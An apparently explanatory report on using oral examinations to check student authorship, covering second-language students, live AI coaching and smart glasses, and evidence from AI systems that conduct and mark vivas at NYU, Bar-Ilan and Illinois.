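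The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes a case in which Turnitin flagged a student's paper and the lecturer, Taylor Hahn, asked on a video call to see notes and other materials. The student immediately produced drafts and highlighted PDFs, which convinced Hahn that the software was wrong. Over that spring, Hahn noticed that Turnitin flagged international students much more often. This pattern is one teacher's impression of an early version of the detector, but the student's case shows that drafts can settle an accusation without relying on the student's spoken English.

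### What can a department do?

#### Show the question and allow time

An examiner could hand over each question on a card while reading it aloud. The student would not have to remember an unfamiliar sentence while composing a reply, and would not see the question early enough to rehearse an answer. The examiner can also write down a key word from each follow-up question for the student to see. Yanchenko also recommends announcing the topic of a question before asking it, such as the student's sources.

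Thinking time is almost as easy to provide. Examiners should expect silences, and can set the number of topics rather than a time limit, as they might for a student who stammers.

#### Offer another language

Answering in their first language may let students show much more of what they know. It need not weaken the check on authorship, since the examiner can still ask why the student dropped an argument or chose a source. Bar-Ilan University's automated examination offers a choice of language, but to offer the same choice, a department with human examiners needs someone who knows both the language and the subject.

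An interpreter is a less attractive substitute. Akehurst and colleagues describe a study in which people gave less detail through an interpreter than when they spoke directly, and examiners want detail. Some students may also have learned the technical terms only in English. Yanchenko suggests asking the same students some questions in Japanese and others in English, which would help measure how much the language matters. Until someone does this, departments could let students choose a language or mix them.

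#### Mark the ideas

Yanchenko awarded points for particular ideas, such as recognising that a p-value assumes there is no real effect. One student said "there is no differences" but covered all the main points, so the grammar did not matter. Students were harder to mark when they called an extreme result "surprising" but could not say what they meant. Examiners can agree in advance which simple words they will accept for a technical idea, and ask for an example or a sketch when they are unsure.

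Fluency may still influence marks even when it is left out of the marking criteria. Warning examiners about accents is easy, but Lev-Ari and Keysar's experiment suggests that a warning may not be enough for heavy accents. For borderline results, a second examiner could mark a transcript that a person has checked against the recording.

In an authorship interview, staff should accept drafts and notes in any language and look at them before judging how well the student speaks. A page of handwritten Japanese notes on rent control, with two arguments crossed out, may be better evidence of who wrote the essay than ten minutes of hesitant English.

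## Can AI coach a student during the viva?

In live AI coaching, an AI system picks up the examiner's question during the viva, writes an answer, and passes it to the student on a screen, through an earpiece or in smart glasses. Job applicants already use such tools. According to Built In, a site about technology careers, interview assistants transcribe the interviewer's speech and generate replies for the applicant to read aloud.

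Coaching during a viva undermines it more than preparing beforehand does. A student who has studied a bought essay well enough to discuss it at least understands it, but a coached student may understand nothing, so their good result is not evidence of understanding or authorship.

In the hypothetical class of 200, examiners caught 15 of the 20 students who had outsourced their work. Suppose eight of the 20 had coaching good enough to get them through. Examiners would catch about nine of the other 12, so the detection rate would fall from 75% to 45%. The examiners would still wrongly suspect 18 genuine authors, so only a third of their suspicions would be correct.

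### Video calls and examination rooms

How easily help can reach a student depends on where the viva takes place:

| Setting | Where help could come from | What staff can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised video call | The student's computer, another device, a wearable device or a person off camera | A recording, afterwards |
| Supervised video call | The same sources, with a greater risk that someone notices | The student's face, a shared screen and part of the room |
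| Room with an examiner | Mainly a wearable device | The student, the desk and the equipment |

Students took New York University's automated examination at home, unsupervised, and had to record themselves with a webcam and microphone, partly to deter live help. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos, who built the system, call live AI coaching "not fully preventable". They think neither the transcript nor the video would expose a fluent student who repeated coached answers naturally. They expect the recording to deter a helper in the room, but don't guarantee that a reviewer would spot one.

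They claim only to have raised the effort of cheating above the level at which AI offers "a free ride". That is probably true in comparison with an unsupervised essay, but they did not measure how much effort coaching took or how many students tried it. They also argue that a rehearsed answer breaks down within one or two follow-up questions. This argument doesn't apply to coaching, because the software can pick up the follow-up questions too.

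A human examiner on a video call can ask a student to share their entire screen and turn off background filters. Meta now requires both of job candidates in most interviews, an interviewer told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry. Meta's interviewers must also record whether they suspect cheating and justify any suspicion. A university could copy these rules at almost no cost. But a shared screen doesn't reveal help from outside that screen, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring* predicts that employers will find bans on AI help hard or impossible to enforce in remote interviews.

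#### Impersonation

Somebody else can also take a remote viva in the student's place. At New York University, the system at first checked the student's name and university ID against the class list. The next class received personal links instead. A student could give any of these to a friend, so the webcam recording is the better safeguard if someone compares it with a photograph of the student.

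Synthetic video could defeat that comparison. United Nations University's *The New Arms Race* lists deepfake avatars, which put an artificial face and voice on a video call, among the tools that applicants use in remote job interviews. No case from a university viva seems to have become public. Examiners who have taught the student would have a good chance of noticing a stranger. At an in-person viva, they can also check a student card.

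### Smart glasses in examinations

In September 2026, Forman reported for the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ that an invigilator at the University of Auckland had seen a student wearing smart glasses in a test. Staff had announced beforehand that students could not wear them, so the student had broken the rule whether or not the glasses supplied any answers. Staff took the glasses away and let the student finish, and the university later imposed a penalty that it would not describe.

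Several similar cases occurred in Asia that year. Officials in South Korea caught three people wearing AI glasses in an examination for electrical and fire-protection engineers, and two more in an English test (Jung, *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble*, 2026). South China Agricultural University disciplined several students for bringing smart glasses and other devices into their finals (Global Times, *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams*, 2026). In Taiwan, invigilators at a medical school's entrance examination noticed a candidate staring oddly at the paper, then found that the candidate's glasses frame was warm, according to a CNN report on KEYT's website.

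Thomas Corbin, who studies assessment at Deakin University, told Times Higher Education that he thinks most such discoveries are "just happenstance" (*‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic*, 2026). Someone happens to see something, or another student reports it. The cases therefore show that people take these devices into examinations, but not how many do or what share invigilators catch.

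The same article reports that in 2025, engineers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used a pair of the glasses to generate answers to an undergraduate examination. The answers earned 92.5%, which would have placed the glasses in the top five of more than 100 students. The score does not show whether an invigilator would have noticed someone using the glasses.

None of these incidents or tests involved a viva, so they are only indirect evidence about vivas. Coaching is easier in a viva in one respect, because a device needs only a microphone to hear the examiner, whereas it needs a camera to read a written exam paper. But the student has to take in the answer and say it convincingly to a person a metre away, which is harder than copying it out over several minutes. Nobody has measured whether vivas are easier or harder to coach overall.

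#### Are oral examinations any safer?

Corbin and his colleagues Sue Sharpe and Phillip Dawson think wearable AI threatens in-person orals as well as written examinations. In Deakin University's *The exam hall may not save assessment from AI* (2026), Corbin argues that universities have relied on physically separating students from AI, which works only if they can tell when a student is using it. A student with a wearable device doesn't have to hide a phone or glance at a second screen. Some devices respond to small gestures or muscle movements, according to Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn* (2026).

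The Taiwanese candidate did give observers a visible sign, so Corbin's claim that the devices leave no reliable trace applies better to future models than to all current ones. Corbin accepts that wearable AI is not yet widespread or very capable. The answers in the Hong Kong result were excellent, which suggests that the hardware is the weak point. But Meta's Ray-Ban glasses sold seven million pairs in 2025, and other large companies are releasing their own.

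In CQUniversity's *Smart glasses make students better cheats*, another Australian academic, the university's Professor Purnell, recommends oral examinations as one of the "more resilient approaches" to smart glasses. Purnell also says that a question is no longer a strong measure of learning if AI can answer it instantly. Many viva questions are weak by that standard, because an AI system that has the student's essay could explain the main claim, or suggest a plausible reason for choosing Berlin, as readily as it could answer a written question.

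### What can job interviews tell us?

Interviews are more like vivas than written examinations are, because the candidate has to answer a person in real time. But the evidence from interviews is still indirect, since interviewers usually ask strangers about general skills, while a viva examiner can ask about the student's own work.

AI coaching appears to be common in job interviews. Built In reports a 2025 survey by Blind, an anonymous networking app for professionals, in which 20% of American workers said they had secretly used AI during interviews. Blind's users may not be typical of workers in general. In another survey, reported by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, 59% of hiring managers suspected candidates of using AI during live assessments. Some of those candidates may not have used it.

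The most useful experiment is by interviewing.io, a company that runs practice interviews for software engineers. Mroczka, in *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?*, describes how the company told experienced engineers to rely on ChatGPT during an interview instead of their own skills. Their interviewers believed the study was about how consistently interviewers make decisions. Some asked standard questions from LeetCode, a website of programming problems, some changed those questions slightly, and others wrote new ones. The company analysed 32 interviews:

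| Type of question | Interviews | Candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from LeetCode | 11 | 73% |
| Slightly changed | 9 | 67% |
| Newly written | 12 | 25% |

In the company's ordinary practice interviews, 53% of candidates pass.

No interviewer reported suspecting that a candidate had cheated, although the survey afterwards gave them several chances to raise concerns. When candidates gave stilted answers because they did not understand what ChatGPT had written, interviewers blamed a lack of practice. Interviewers were confident in their decisions in 72% of cases.

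Even if interviewers like these reported coaching 9% of the time, 32 interviews would pass without a report only about one time in 20, so their true detection rate was probably very low. But the interviews were audio-only, nobody had told the interviewers to look for cheating, and the company had picked candidates who thought they could get away with it. An examiner who can see the student and knows about coaching should do better, but may also suspect more students who have no help.

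The experiment is also old. Business Today's *ChatGPT is so good that tech interviewers can't tell* reported it in February 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. The low pass rate on new questions mostly reflects what ChatGPT could not solve at the time, so original questions probably offer much less protection now. All the candidates also found the interview harder while managing ChatGPT, and that difficulty may have lasted longer. One gave a perfect solution, then stumbled when the interviewer asked how its running time would grow with the size of the input.

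### Would an examiner notice?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether examiners in a viva can tell coached students from uncoached ones. The interviewing.io study comes closest, but every candidate in it had help, so it couldn't measure how often interviewers wrongly suspect candidates who had none. An interviewer who never suspects anyone would have produced the same result.

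A better experiment would have half the students write their own essays and give the other half finished ones, then provide AI coaching during the viva to half of each set. Researchers need all four groups because a student who wrote their own essay might also use coaching out of nervousness. Detecting the coaching would prove that the student broke the rules of the viva, but not that they had outsourced the essay.

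Examiners would not know which group each student was in. After each viva they would give a mark, say whether they suspected coaching, and say separately whether they thought the student had written the essay. The researchers could warn half the examiners about coaching beforehand to see how much a warning helps them detect it and how many uncoached students it leads them to suspect. The study should include enough second-language speakers and students who stammer to compare their false-positive rates with those of other students.

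If the false-positive rate were about 5%, researchers would need roughly 200 uncoached vivas to estimate it to within three percentage points. With 100 coached vivas, they could estimate the detection rate to within about ten points. At 15 minutes each, these 300 vivas would take 75 hours, and researchers would have to repeat them to compare video calls with in-person vivas. Some universities already spend more than 75 hours on vivas in a single course.

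Software that analyses the student's face is a possible alternative. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports that a system judged from facial expressions and head movements how honestly candidates presented themselves, and did much better than human interviewers. The study examined how applicants promote themselves and did not test for coaching. A university would also need to know how such software treats a student whose face tenses during a stammer before letting it influence a decision.

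### Which countermeasures are worth the cost?

No one has measured how much any countermeasure reduces coaching in vivas, so a department has to judge each one by the sources of help it removes and the burden it places on students and staff.

#### Meeting in person

Holding the viva in a room instead of over a video call removes most of the easy ways to coach a student, because the student no longer controls the computer, the camera or who else is present. Coaching is then largely limited to wearable devices. The main drawback is the space and scheduling required, which can be considerable for a large class. A department that can't do this for everyone could hold routine vivas online, let them count for few marks, and keep its rooms for authorship interviews.

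#### Controlling the room and equipment

Examiners can have students leave phones and bags by the door and use a university computer if they need one. These precautions are easy to take and deal with visible devices.

Smart glasses are harder to detect. During a midterm at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in Seoul, a teaching assistant inspected students' glasses one by one (Jeon, 2026, *Smart glasses, AI ushering in new era of cheating on college campuses*). Several Chinese provinces have introduced compulsory inspections of candidates' glasses and more electronic security gates (CQUniversity, *Unis are going back to in‑person exams*). Checking one student before a viva is much quicker than checking a hall, but the examiner still has to know what to look for. Security gates might find more, but few departments would accept the cost for a ten-minute conversation about an essay.

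#### Quick follow-up questions

Follow-up questions make coaching harder, because the student has to listen to the examiner while taking in the next answer. The case of the candidate who stumbled at interviewing.io suggests that follow-ups can expose someone who does not understand what they are repeating. SHRM reports that Testlify, which sells hiring tests, treats a strong test result followed by weak answers about it as a sign of AI use. However, Testlify has a commercial interest in finding such signs, and genuine authors often give weak answers too.

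Examiners should not try to counter AI coaching by demanding faster answers, because a student waiting for an AI's reply and a student searching for an English word may both pause for six seconds. As AI replies get faster, a strict time limit would catch fewer coached students while remaining just as hard on everyone else.

Examiners are safer keeping a relaxed pace and asking follow-ups that build on one another. An examiner might ask which data were missing for Vienna, then how the conclusion would change if those data existed, then which paragraph the student would rewrite first. An AI coach can help with each answer, but the student has to keep the answers consistent and connect them to the submitted text.

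#### Sketching and editing together

Examiners can also make AI coaching harder by having students work on something in front of them. Students might redraw a circuit with one sensor removed, or change a line of their program and predict the result. A spoken answer from an AI is less useful here, because the student has to turn it into a correct drawing or edit. Glasses with a camera and a display could still help the student.

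There is little evidence for this method. Organisers of the computing workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* planned to discuss having students modify their own homework live, but the group ran out of time. The web-page experiment by Balepur and colleagues also suggests that editing doesn't reliably reveal authorship. The method takes only a few minutes and some paper, though, and it tests understanding well. Students who cannot see the page or hold a pen could describe the change and let the examiner make it.

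#### Banning wearable devices

Many institutions have started with a ban. South Korea's education ministry told regional offices to prohibit AI glasses in examination rooms. Chung-Ang University's medical school had already banned them in September 2025 and told supervisors to look for unusually thick frames and students who keep touching their glasses. Jung points out that this advice may already be out of date. Samsung's latest glasses, unveiled in July 2026, have slim frames and no display, and work by voice.

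If a student needs smart glasses to see, Auckland's invigilators can tape over the cameras, the computer scientist Ulrich Speidel told Forman. That makes sense in a written examination, where the device has to read the paper. It would help much less in a viva, because a microphone could still pick up the questions.

Corbin and colleagues argue that an unenforceable ban creates an "enforcement illusion", in which a university keeps describing its examinations as free of AI without good grounds. This is a strong objection to relying on a ban, but less so to having one. The rule at Auckland gave staff a clear basis for acting when they did notice the glasses, and it probably discourages some students from cheating. A ban is also easy to announce, though most of the burden falls on students who have a good reason to wear the device.

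### Students who need a device or more time

Some students wear these devices because they can't take part easily without them. Blind and partially sighted people often use glasses with cameras, and other wearables provide captions or translation (Monash University's *PAAIR challenge conversation*). *How useful are smart glasses in improving accessibility in higher education?* (Nicholson-Benn, 2026) gives the example of captioning glasses for deaf students. *AI Smart Glasses and the Future of Academic Integrity* (Eaton, Kumar and colleagues) argues that treating AI glasses simply as cheating devices overlooks these uses.

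A strict search can also humiliate students who have no AI device. Corbin asks what happens when a teacher has to wonder what is under a Muslim student's headdress, or whether another student really needs hearing aids. He thinks universities should design assessment that does not depend on separating students from technology, and perhaps stop holding exams. That might suit a course that teaches people to work with AI, but it would not help staff in an authorship interview, who need to hear the student's own account.

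Departments can avoid most of these confrontations by agreeing on aids before the day of the viva. Disability staff could approve a hearing aid or a pair of glasses and tell the examiner only that the student may wear it. If the student needs captions, the university could supply a desk screen that runs only captions and that both student and examiner can see. A student who relies on translation could have the questions on cards in both languages.

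Examiners should also protect students' time to think. Those who worry about coaching may treat silence, an averted gaze or an oddly formal phrase as evidence of it, but all three are common among nervous students and people speaking a second language. An examiner who suspects coaching can ask the student to explain the last answer in simpler words or with a sketch, and should record the student's response, not the length of the pause, as evidence.

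## Can an AI system conduct and mark the viva?

An AI examiner is an AI system that asks the questions in a viva and often marks the answers too. AI examiners can examine many students at once for a few dollars or less per student, and their marks have counted towards students' grades at New York University (NYU) and Bar-Ilan University. Neither university has compared those marks with independent human examiners' marks in a controlled study, so we know much less about how accurately these systems mark than about whether they can run.

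| | New York University | Bar-Ilan University |
|---|---|---|
| Course | Managing AI products | Operating systems |
| Students | 36, then 37 | 247 |
| Questions and answers | Spoken | Typed |
| What the AI examiner had read | A description of the student's project | The student's code |
| Place | Wherever the student chose, with a webcam recording | A recorded room, on a locked-down computer |
| Marking | Three models that read one another's marks | One model, given separate instructions for the answers and the code |

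### New York University's spoken examination

Ipeirotis and Rizakos used their system for the final examination of an undergraduate course in autumn 2025 and spring 2026. After checking the student's identity, the system asked about the student's project, then about one of eight real cases from the course. One team had designed a tool that scans contracts for hostile clauses. The system could ask a member of that team whether a missed clause or a false alarm would be worse, and then what the mistake would mean for the user. It had no access to the team's slides or code, so it could not ask how they had arrived at a particular figure in the slides.

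Three models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, then marked the transcript. Each gave up to four marks for each of five criteria, such as how well the student explained the product's risks. In a second round, each model read the other two models' marks, reasons and quotations from the transcript, and could revise its own marks. Claude then combined the results into a mark out of 20.

In one examination about the contract tool, a model lowered a mark to 3 because another had flagged the student's failure to consider second-order effects. It kept its 4 for risk, citing the student's proposal to pass difficult cases to in-house lawyers. Models that simply averaged their marks would not have behaved this way, but one well-argued revision does not show that the other revisions were right.

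#### What went wrong?

In the first term, the examiner asked two or more separate questions in 31% of its questioning turns. One student complained that it "kept asking 3 to 4 questions at the same time". Instructing it to ask one question at a time did not solve the problem. For the second term, Ipeirotis and Rizakos added a program that detected multiple questions and made the model try again, and the share fell to 11%.

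They also told the marking models to assess only the parts a student had answered. This protected students who lost track of the other parts, but it also let a student answer only the easiest of three questions without losing marks for the rest.

The examiner was also bad at choosing cases at random. A case about the property company Zillow came up in six of seven examinations before staff removed it from the list. A case about predictive policing then came up in 14 of 22. Students who heard about this from classmates could have prepared the likely case. In the second term, an ordinary program drew the cases, and no case came up in more than eight of the 37 examinations.

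When students asked the AI examiner to repeat a question, it often reworded it in a way that changed what was being asked. Students also found its voice, which was cloned from a professor's conference speech, aggressive. One wrote, "Make it less mean." A calmer voice ended those complaints, but the examiner still reworded questions, though less often. A human examiner can make most of these mistakes too, but a fault in an AI examiner can affect a whole class before anyone reads a transcript.

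### What does agreement between the models show?

The three models often disagreed at first, and agreed much more after reading one another's marks:

| | Autumn 2025, before | Autumn 2025, after | Spring 2026, before | Spring 2026, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three gave the same mark on a criterion | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Marks differed by two or more | 11% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

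Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after allowing for chance. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same marks were handed out at random. An alpha of 0.52 therefore means that the models disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance, and an alpha of 0.86 means 14% as much. Researchers usually want at least 0.80.

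Only the first-round figures measure how well the models agree independently, and both are below 0.80. The later figures show how far the models converged after receiving one another's assessments, much like two human examiners who confer before settling a grade.

Agreement between models does not prove that their marks are valid, any more than agreement between human examiners does. If all three models gave every student one mark too many for experimentation, alpha would be the same, because it measures only how closely their marks agree.

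Discussion can also raise alpha while making some marks worse. In autumn 2025, Gemini's average mark was initially 16.3 out of 20 and Claude's was 13.0. After the discussion, Gemini's fell by 1.3 and Claude's rose by 0.9. If either model was right to begin with, the discussion moved that model's marks in the wrong direction.

The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 examinations that term. The instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their lower marks. Perhaps the instructor, knowing that the course had covered some topics badly, had overlooked gaps out of sympathy that the models marked down. But because the instructor had already read the models' detailed arguments, this agreement is not an independent check on the lower marks. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call the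 comparison informal and say that validation would require experts to mark without seeing the models' results.

Their rule for sending an examination to a human has a similar weakness. It flags an examination if Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one mark out of 20, or if Gemini is more than two marks from their midpoint. In spring 2026 it flagged one student in 37. That keeps the human workload small, but the rule can't catch a mistake that all three models make.

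### Bar-Ilan's typed examination

In spring 2026, Sarne and colleagues used an AI examiner at Bar-Ilan in a course with three programming exercises. It read each student's program before asking questions about it. One lecture group, with 84 students, took the examination on the first exercise. The other, with 163, took it on the second, and everyone was due to take it on the third. There were 546 sittings, including retakes and a few that broke down. The team believes this was the first time a running course had combined questions drawn from a submission with an examination run entirely by AI, although a talk at SIGCSE (2026), a computing education conference, described a similar tool.

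Students could use AI to write their code. They then had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about it. The AI examiner scored each answer from 1 to 5 and made the next question harder or easier based on the score. A second AI agent then marked the transcript without direct access to the code, and a third marked the code without seeing the transcript. This separation was meant to stop tidy code from improving the oral mark, or a fluent explanation from improving the code mark. The transcript counted for 75% of the grade and the code for 25%.

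#### One student's examination

One student had written a program that received signals, which are short notices that an operating system sends to a running program. The function meant to handle each signal was empty, and a different function printed the messages. The examiner asked why the student hadn't printed them directly from the signal-handling function.

The student answered that this made it easier to keep track of the signals, and that the alternative would be ugly and hard to maintain. The examiner gave the answer 3 out of 5. The reasons were sensible, but the student missed the main technical one, which is that the usual printing command is not safe while a program is handling a signal.

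The student's first answer scored 3 out of 5, so the second question stayed at medium difficulty. It asked what a particular function reset between runs of the program's scheduling algorithms, and why. The student named all three items and explained what would go wrong without the reset. This answer scored 4, so the third question was harder.

The examiner then asked how the program kept its output in the right order when several signals were waiting. The student explained that the program always checked for signals 1, 2 and 3 in that order, so "The order of arrival doesnt matter." The answer earned full marks. The marking agent agreed with all three scores and gave the student 91 out of 100, compared with a median of 88 for that exercise.

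The third answer is good evidence that the student understood the program, but a student who had carefully studied AI-written code could have given it too. The first question came closer to asking how the student had produced the work. The examiner still could not check whether the reasons the student gave were the actual reasons for the original decision.

#### Do the marks measure understanding?

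The oral questions clearly separated students more than the submitted programs did. On the second exercise, over 99% of the students who took the oral scored at least 90 on the automatic tests of their code, while their oral marks ranged from 15 to 93. On the third exercise, oral marks correlated with students' degree averages (0.419), but code marks had almost no correlation with either degree averages (0.045) or oral marks (−0.073).

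Part of the correlation between oral marks and degree averages may come from a general ability to write good explanations. Students who typed more got higher oral marks, and word count alone had a correlation of 0.28 with the degree average. When Sarne and colleagues accounted for length, the correlation fell from 0.415 to 0.349 among the students with both measures. Most of it remained, but word count shows that a measure can track degree averages without assessing whether students understand a program.

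The AI also wrongly deducted code marks in 148 of 216 reviews because of a fault in a file that staff had supplied. The course later gave all the affected students seven extra marks for their code. The correlation between oral and corrected code marks was still almost exactly zero, so the main result did not change. However, the deductions show that an AI marker can repeat one error across most of a class.

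#### What did the authorship ratings find?

The examiner separately rated its confidence that the student had written the code. It looked for details that someone who had worked on the program would know, whether or not the explanation was correct. The system combined these ratings with an assessment of whether the code's style looked machine-generated, but style alone could not produce an adverse finding.

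| Exercise | Sittings | Authorship established | Partly established | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 71 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 162 | 154 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 216 | 213 | 0 | 3 |

Nobody independently checked who had written the programs, so we cannot tell how many of the 19 "not established" and 438 "established" results were correct. The share of "not established" results fell from 11% on the first exercise to 1% on the third. More students may have written their own code by then, or they may have learned how to talk about it. The exercises and the groups taking them also differed. Staff looked at the results, but no result affected a grade.

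The course allowed AI, which makes the ratings harder to interpret. If "established" meant that the student had written the code without much help, 95% would be surprisingly high. The rating might instead mostly identify students who knew their code well.

In the first of two cases where Sarne and colleagues compared signals from the code and the oral exam, the code looked very much like machine output, with the same pattern repeated across four files and no traces of development. But the student could explain why a program can read its standard input only once, and went through a chain of six commands step by step. The system gave an oral mark of 92 and recorded authorship as established.

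This case supports the decision not to penalise students for the style of their code. It is much weaker evidence that the student wrote the code, because a student who had an AI system write the code and then studied it could have given the same explanation.

In the second case, the student could not explain a command that stopped a loop, and wrongly said the loop would continue. The student then asked for another question, saying they had not written that line. The system gave an oral mark of 69, recorded authorship as not established and passed the case to staff. The student's remark is more direct evidence about authorship than the wrong answer. But the course supplied starting code and allowed students to use AI, so not having written a line did not necessarily break any rule.

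#### How secure was the room?

Bar-Ilan controlled outside help much more tightly than NYU, where students could receive live coaching at home. Bar-Ilan's students sat in a dedicated room at a computer that blocked other programs and the web. They left their belongings in a corner, and two cameras recorded them, but nobody supervised the room in person and the door was unlocked.

The instructor watched about five minutes from each hour of recording at double speed and found no violations. Since an hour covered roughly three students, much of each examination went unwatched. The checks would probably have caught a student who used a phone for most of the sitting, but could easily have missed a brief glance at one or a pair of slim smart glasses.

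### Retakes and appeals

Bar-Ilan students could ask to retake an examination, and the teaching assistant reports granting every request. Of the 247 students, 54 retook at least one examination after receiving a mark. This gives 58 cases, counting each student once per exercise. The last oral mark was higher than the first in 45 of them, and the median change was a gain of 11 marks.

Some students had probably learned more about their code or the examination by the retake. But students usually asked for a retake because they were unhappy with their mark, and people who have had an unlucky result tend to do better next time even if nothing else changes. The course counted the last mark, and 12 of the 58 ended with a lower one.

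Students could also appeal to the teaching assistants, who read the code and the transcript. Twenty-one students filed 23 appeals, and the assistants upheld 16 at least in part. Eighteen appeals contested only the marking of the code, and the other five contested the oral examination. Thirteen of the 23 concerned the faulty file.

The assistants upheld all five appeals against the oral examination. The appeals covered about 1% of the 461 graded student-exercise combinations, but this is not the system's error rate, because students who received too many marks had no reason to appeal and those who received too few could ask for a retake instead. The success of all five appeals suggests that a human should be able to overturn an AI examiner's marks. At NYU, only two students asked for a new mark, and neither got one.

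### How reliable is a single sitting?

Sarne and colleagues had the same AI agent mark 50 transcripts five more times each. For 44 transcripts, the five marks were within five points of one another. For the other six, they differed by 6 to 12 points, because a half-point change on one answer could move the student into a different band of the marking table. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently repeated marks separate students, was 0.978.

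That is impressive consistency, but it covers only the marking, because every repeat used the same questions and answers.

The team had oral marks from two sittings, a median of three weeks apart, for 212 students. The correlation between the two sets of marks was only 0.313. In the large introductory computing course that Ellis and colleagues studied, the correlation between marks from two five-minute orals given by staff was similar, at 0.34.

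The two Bar-Ilan sittings covered different programs, and a student may have understood one much better than the other. The 0.313 is therefore more useful for judging how well one sitting represents a student's understanding across the course. It is not the reliability of a viva on one program, which nobody has measured for this system. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a department would need about nine such sittings to reach a reliability of 0.8 across the course. An AI examiner makes nine sittings affordable, but students might not want that many.

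### Have AI examiners been compared with human ones?

The closest comparison is a typed examination that Geoffrey Challen and Craig Zilles built at the University of Illinois for a course in AI literacy. Students had to explain ideas such as the Turing test, defend an opinion or reflect on the course, so it was not a viva on submitted work. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* describes three ways they tested the examination's marking.

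In the first test, AI models played 11 students with different levels of knowledge or ways of cheating. A model playing an ignorant student might accidentally draw on its own knowledge of a real topic such as the Turing test, so the exam covered a made-up scientific method called the Korvath Procedure, and each model was told only what its student was supposed to know. After some revisions, the system gave all 11 the expected grade. This is a clever way to check marks against what each student was told, but the simulated students were simpler than real ones.

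The system did less well with the 11 people who took the course. When a second AI model re-marked their 40 graded attempts, it gave the same grade only 35% of the time. It gave the top grade twice, while the original system had given it 20 times. Agreement was similarly low when the original model re-marked the attempts, so changing the model did not explain the difference.

When the system graded students during the conversation, it sometimes credited them for ideas it had given them. For example, a student who can describe the Turing test only after the examiner asks about its three participants should get less credit than one who mentions the participants without help. The system did not apply this rule consistently. Marking the whole transcript afterwards made such help easier to notice.

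Challen and Zilles each marked the same ten transcripts without seeing the AI's grades. They gave the same grade on six and were within one grade on nine. On the tenth, one gave the highest of four grades and the other gave the third highest. Two AI models that marked the finished transcripts agreed on seven of the ten. The grades from the original examination were at the lenient end of the range.

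These results suggest that an AI marker can be about as consistent as two experienced teachers, but ten transcripts are far too few to establish its accuracy. The sample also included an unusually large share of disputed cases, and Challen had written the system and its marking criteria. No one seems to have published a larger study comparing an AI marker with blinded human examiners in a viva on submitted work.

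Research on other kinds of conversation is more encouraging. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) compared AI and expert ratings of how people handled conflict and managed projects. Two experts agreed moderately with each other (Cohen's kappa, another measure that allows for chance, was between 0.45 and 0.64), and the AI agreed with the experts about as well.

*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) found that an AI marker's ratings of clinical communication had an intraclass correlation of 0.746 with the human consensus, within the range of individual human raters. Both studies suggest that AI can mark a transcript competently. Neither tested whether AI can distinguish a sound explanation of a program from one that is plausible but wrong, or ask the follow-up question that would reveal the difference.

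#### Systems that tested something else

Socratic Mind, which researchers at Georgia Tech helped develop, asks students questions and adapts its follow-ups to their answers. People did the marking in an early pilot with 600 students. Lee, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic Mind*, later studied the tool as optional practice in an online computing course. They randomly assigned 579 students to practise one of two units for extra credit, and analysed the 171 who finished both the practice and a survey on time. Students who had used the tool on a unit gained more on quizzes than those who had not. The study tested whether practice helped students learn, not how accurately an AI could mark them or identify outsourced work. Students who volunteer for extra work may also not be typical.

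The online course company Coursera has developed a tool for written vivas that generates questions from a student's submission. BW Education's *Coursera Launches GenAI-Powered Tools to Enhance Academic Integrity* describes it as a pilot with selected customers. The tool gives human graders a detailed analysis, and they make the final decision.

### Has anyone tested an AI examiner on known authors?

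In *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025), Church, Drake and Harris describe a viva simulator they built to judge authorship. They tested it on one person, Lyndon Drake, using an essay Drake wrote as an Oxford undergraduate in 2012. Drake answered its five demanding questions well, and it reported 95% confidence that Drake was the author.

The result was correct, but a simulator that gave everyone 95% would have produced the same result. Church and colleagues did not test it on anyone who had studied the essay but not written it, so the demonstration provides neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. Drake was also a theologian by then, and another theologian might have answered the same questions convincingly. The team recommends using the simulator only in a supervised room, because a student elsewhere could paste in answers from another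 AI. It also recommends giving the transcript to a human examiner.

The greCAPTCHA experiment by Payan and colleagues is a better test, because an AI system questioned researchers about unfamiliar papers as well as their own. But the system asked its questions in a batch and could not follow up on answers. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an adaptive AI examiner questioned both students known to have written their work and students known to have outsourced it.

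### What do AI examinations cost?

| Examination | AI cost per examination | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| NYU, autumn 2025 | $0.29 | Marking |
| NYU, spring 2026 | $0.96 (estimated) | Marking, with a more expensive model combining the marks |
| Bar-Ilan | At most $1.37 on average | Questions and marking |
| Illinois | $0.27 (median) | Questions and marking |

NYU also paid $99 a month for the voice service. A university that used its full monthly allowance would pay about $3.40 for a 30-minute examination, including marking. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders paid $25 an hour would have cost about $750 for the first class, or $21 per student.

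AI examinations still take staff time. At Bar-Ilan, a teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running the system, and staff spent another two or three hours per exercise checking possible topics. The instructor spent about six hours on the recordings. The total was a little over 50 hours, compared with 146 hours for people to conduct the same sittings.

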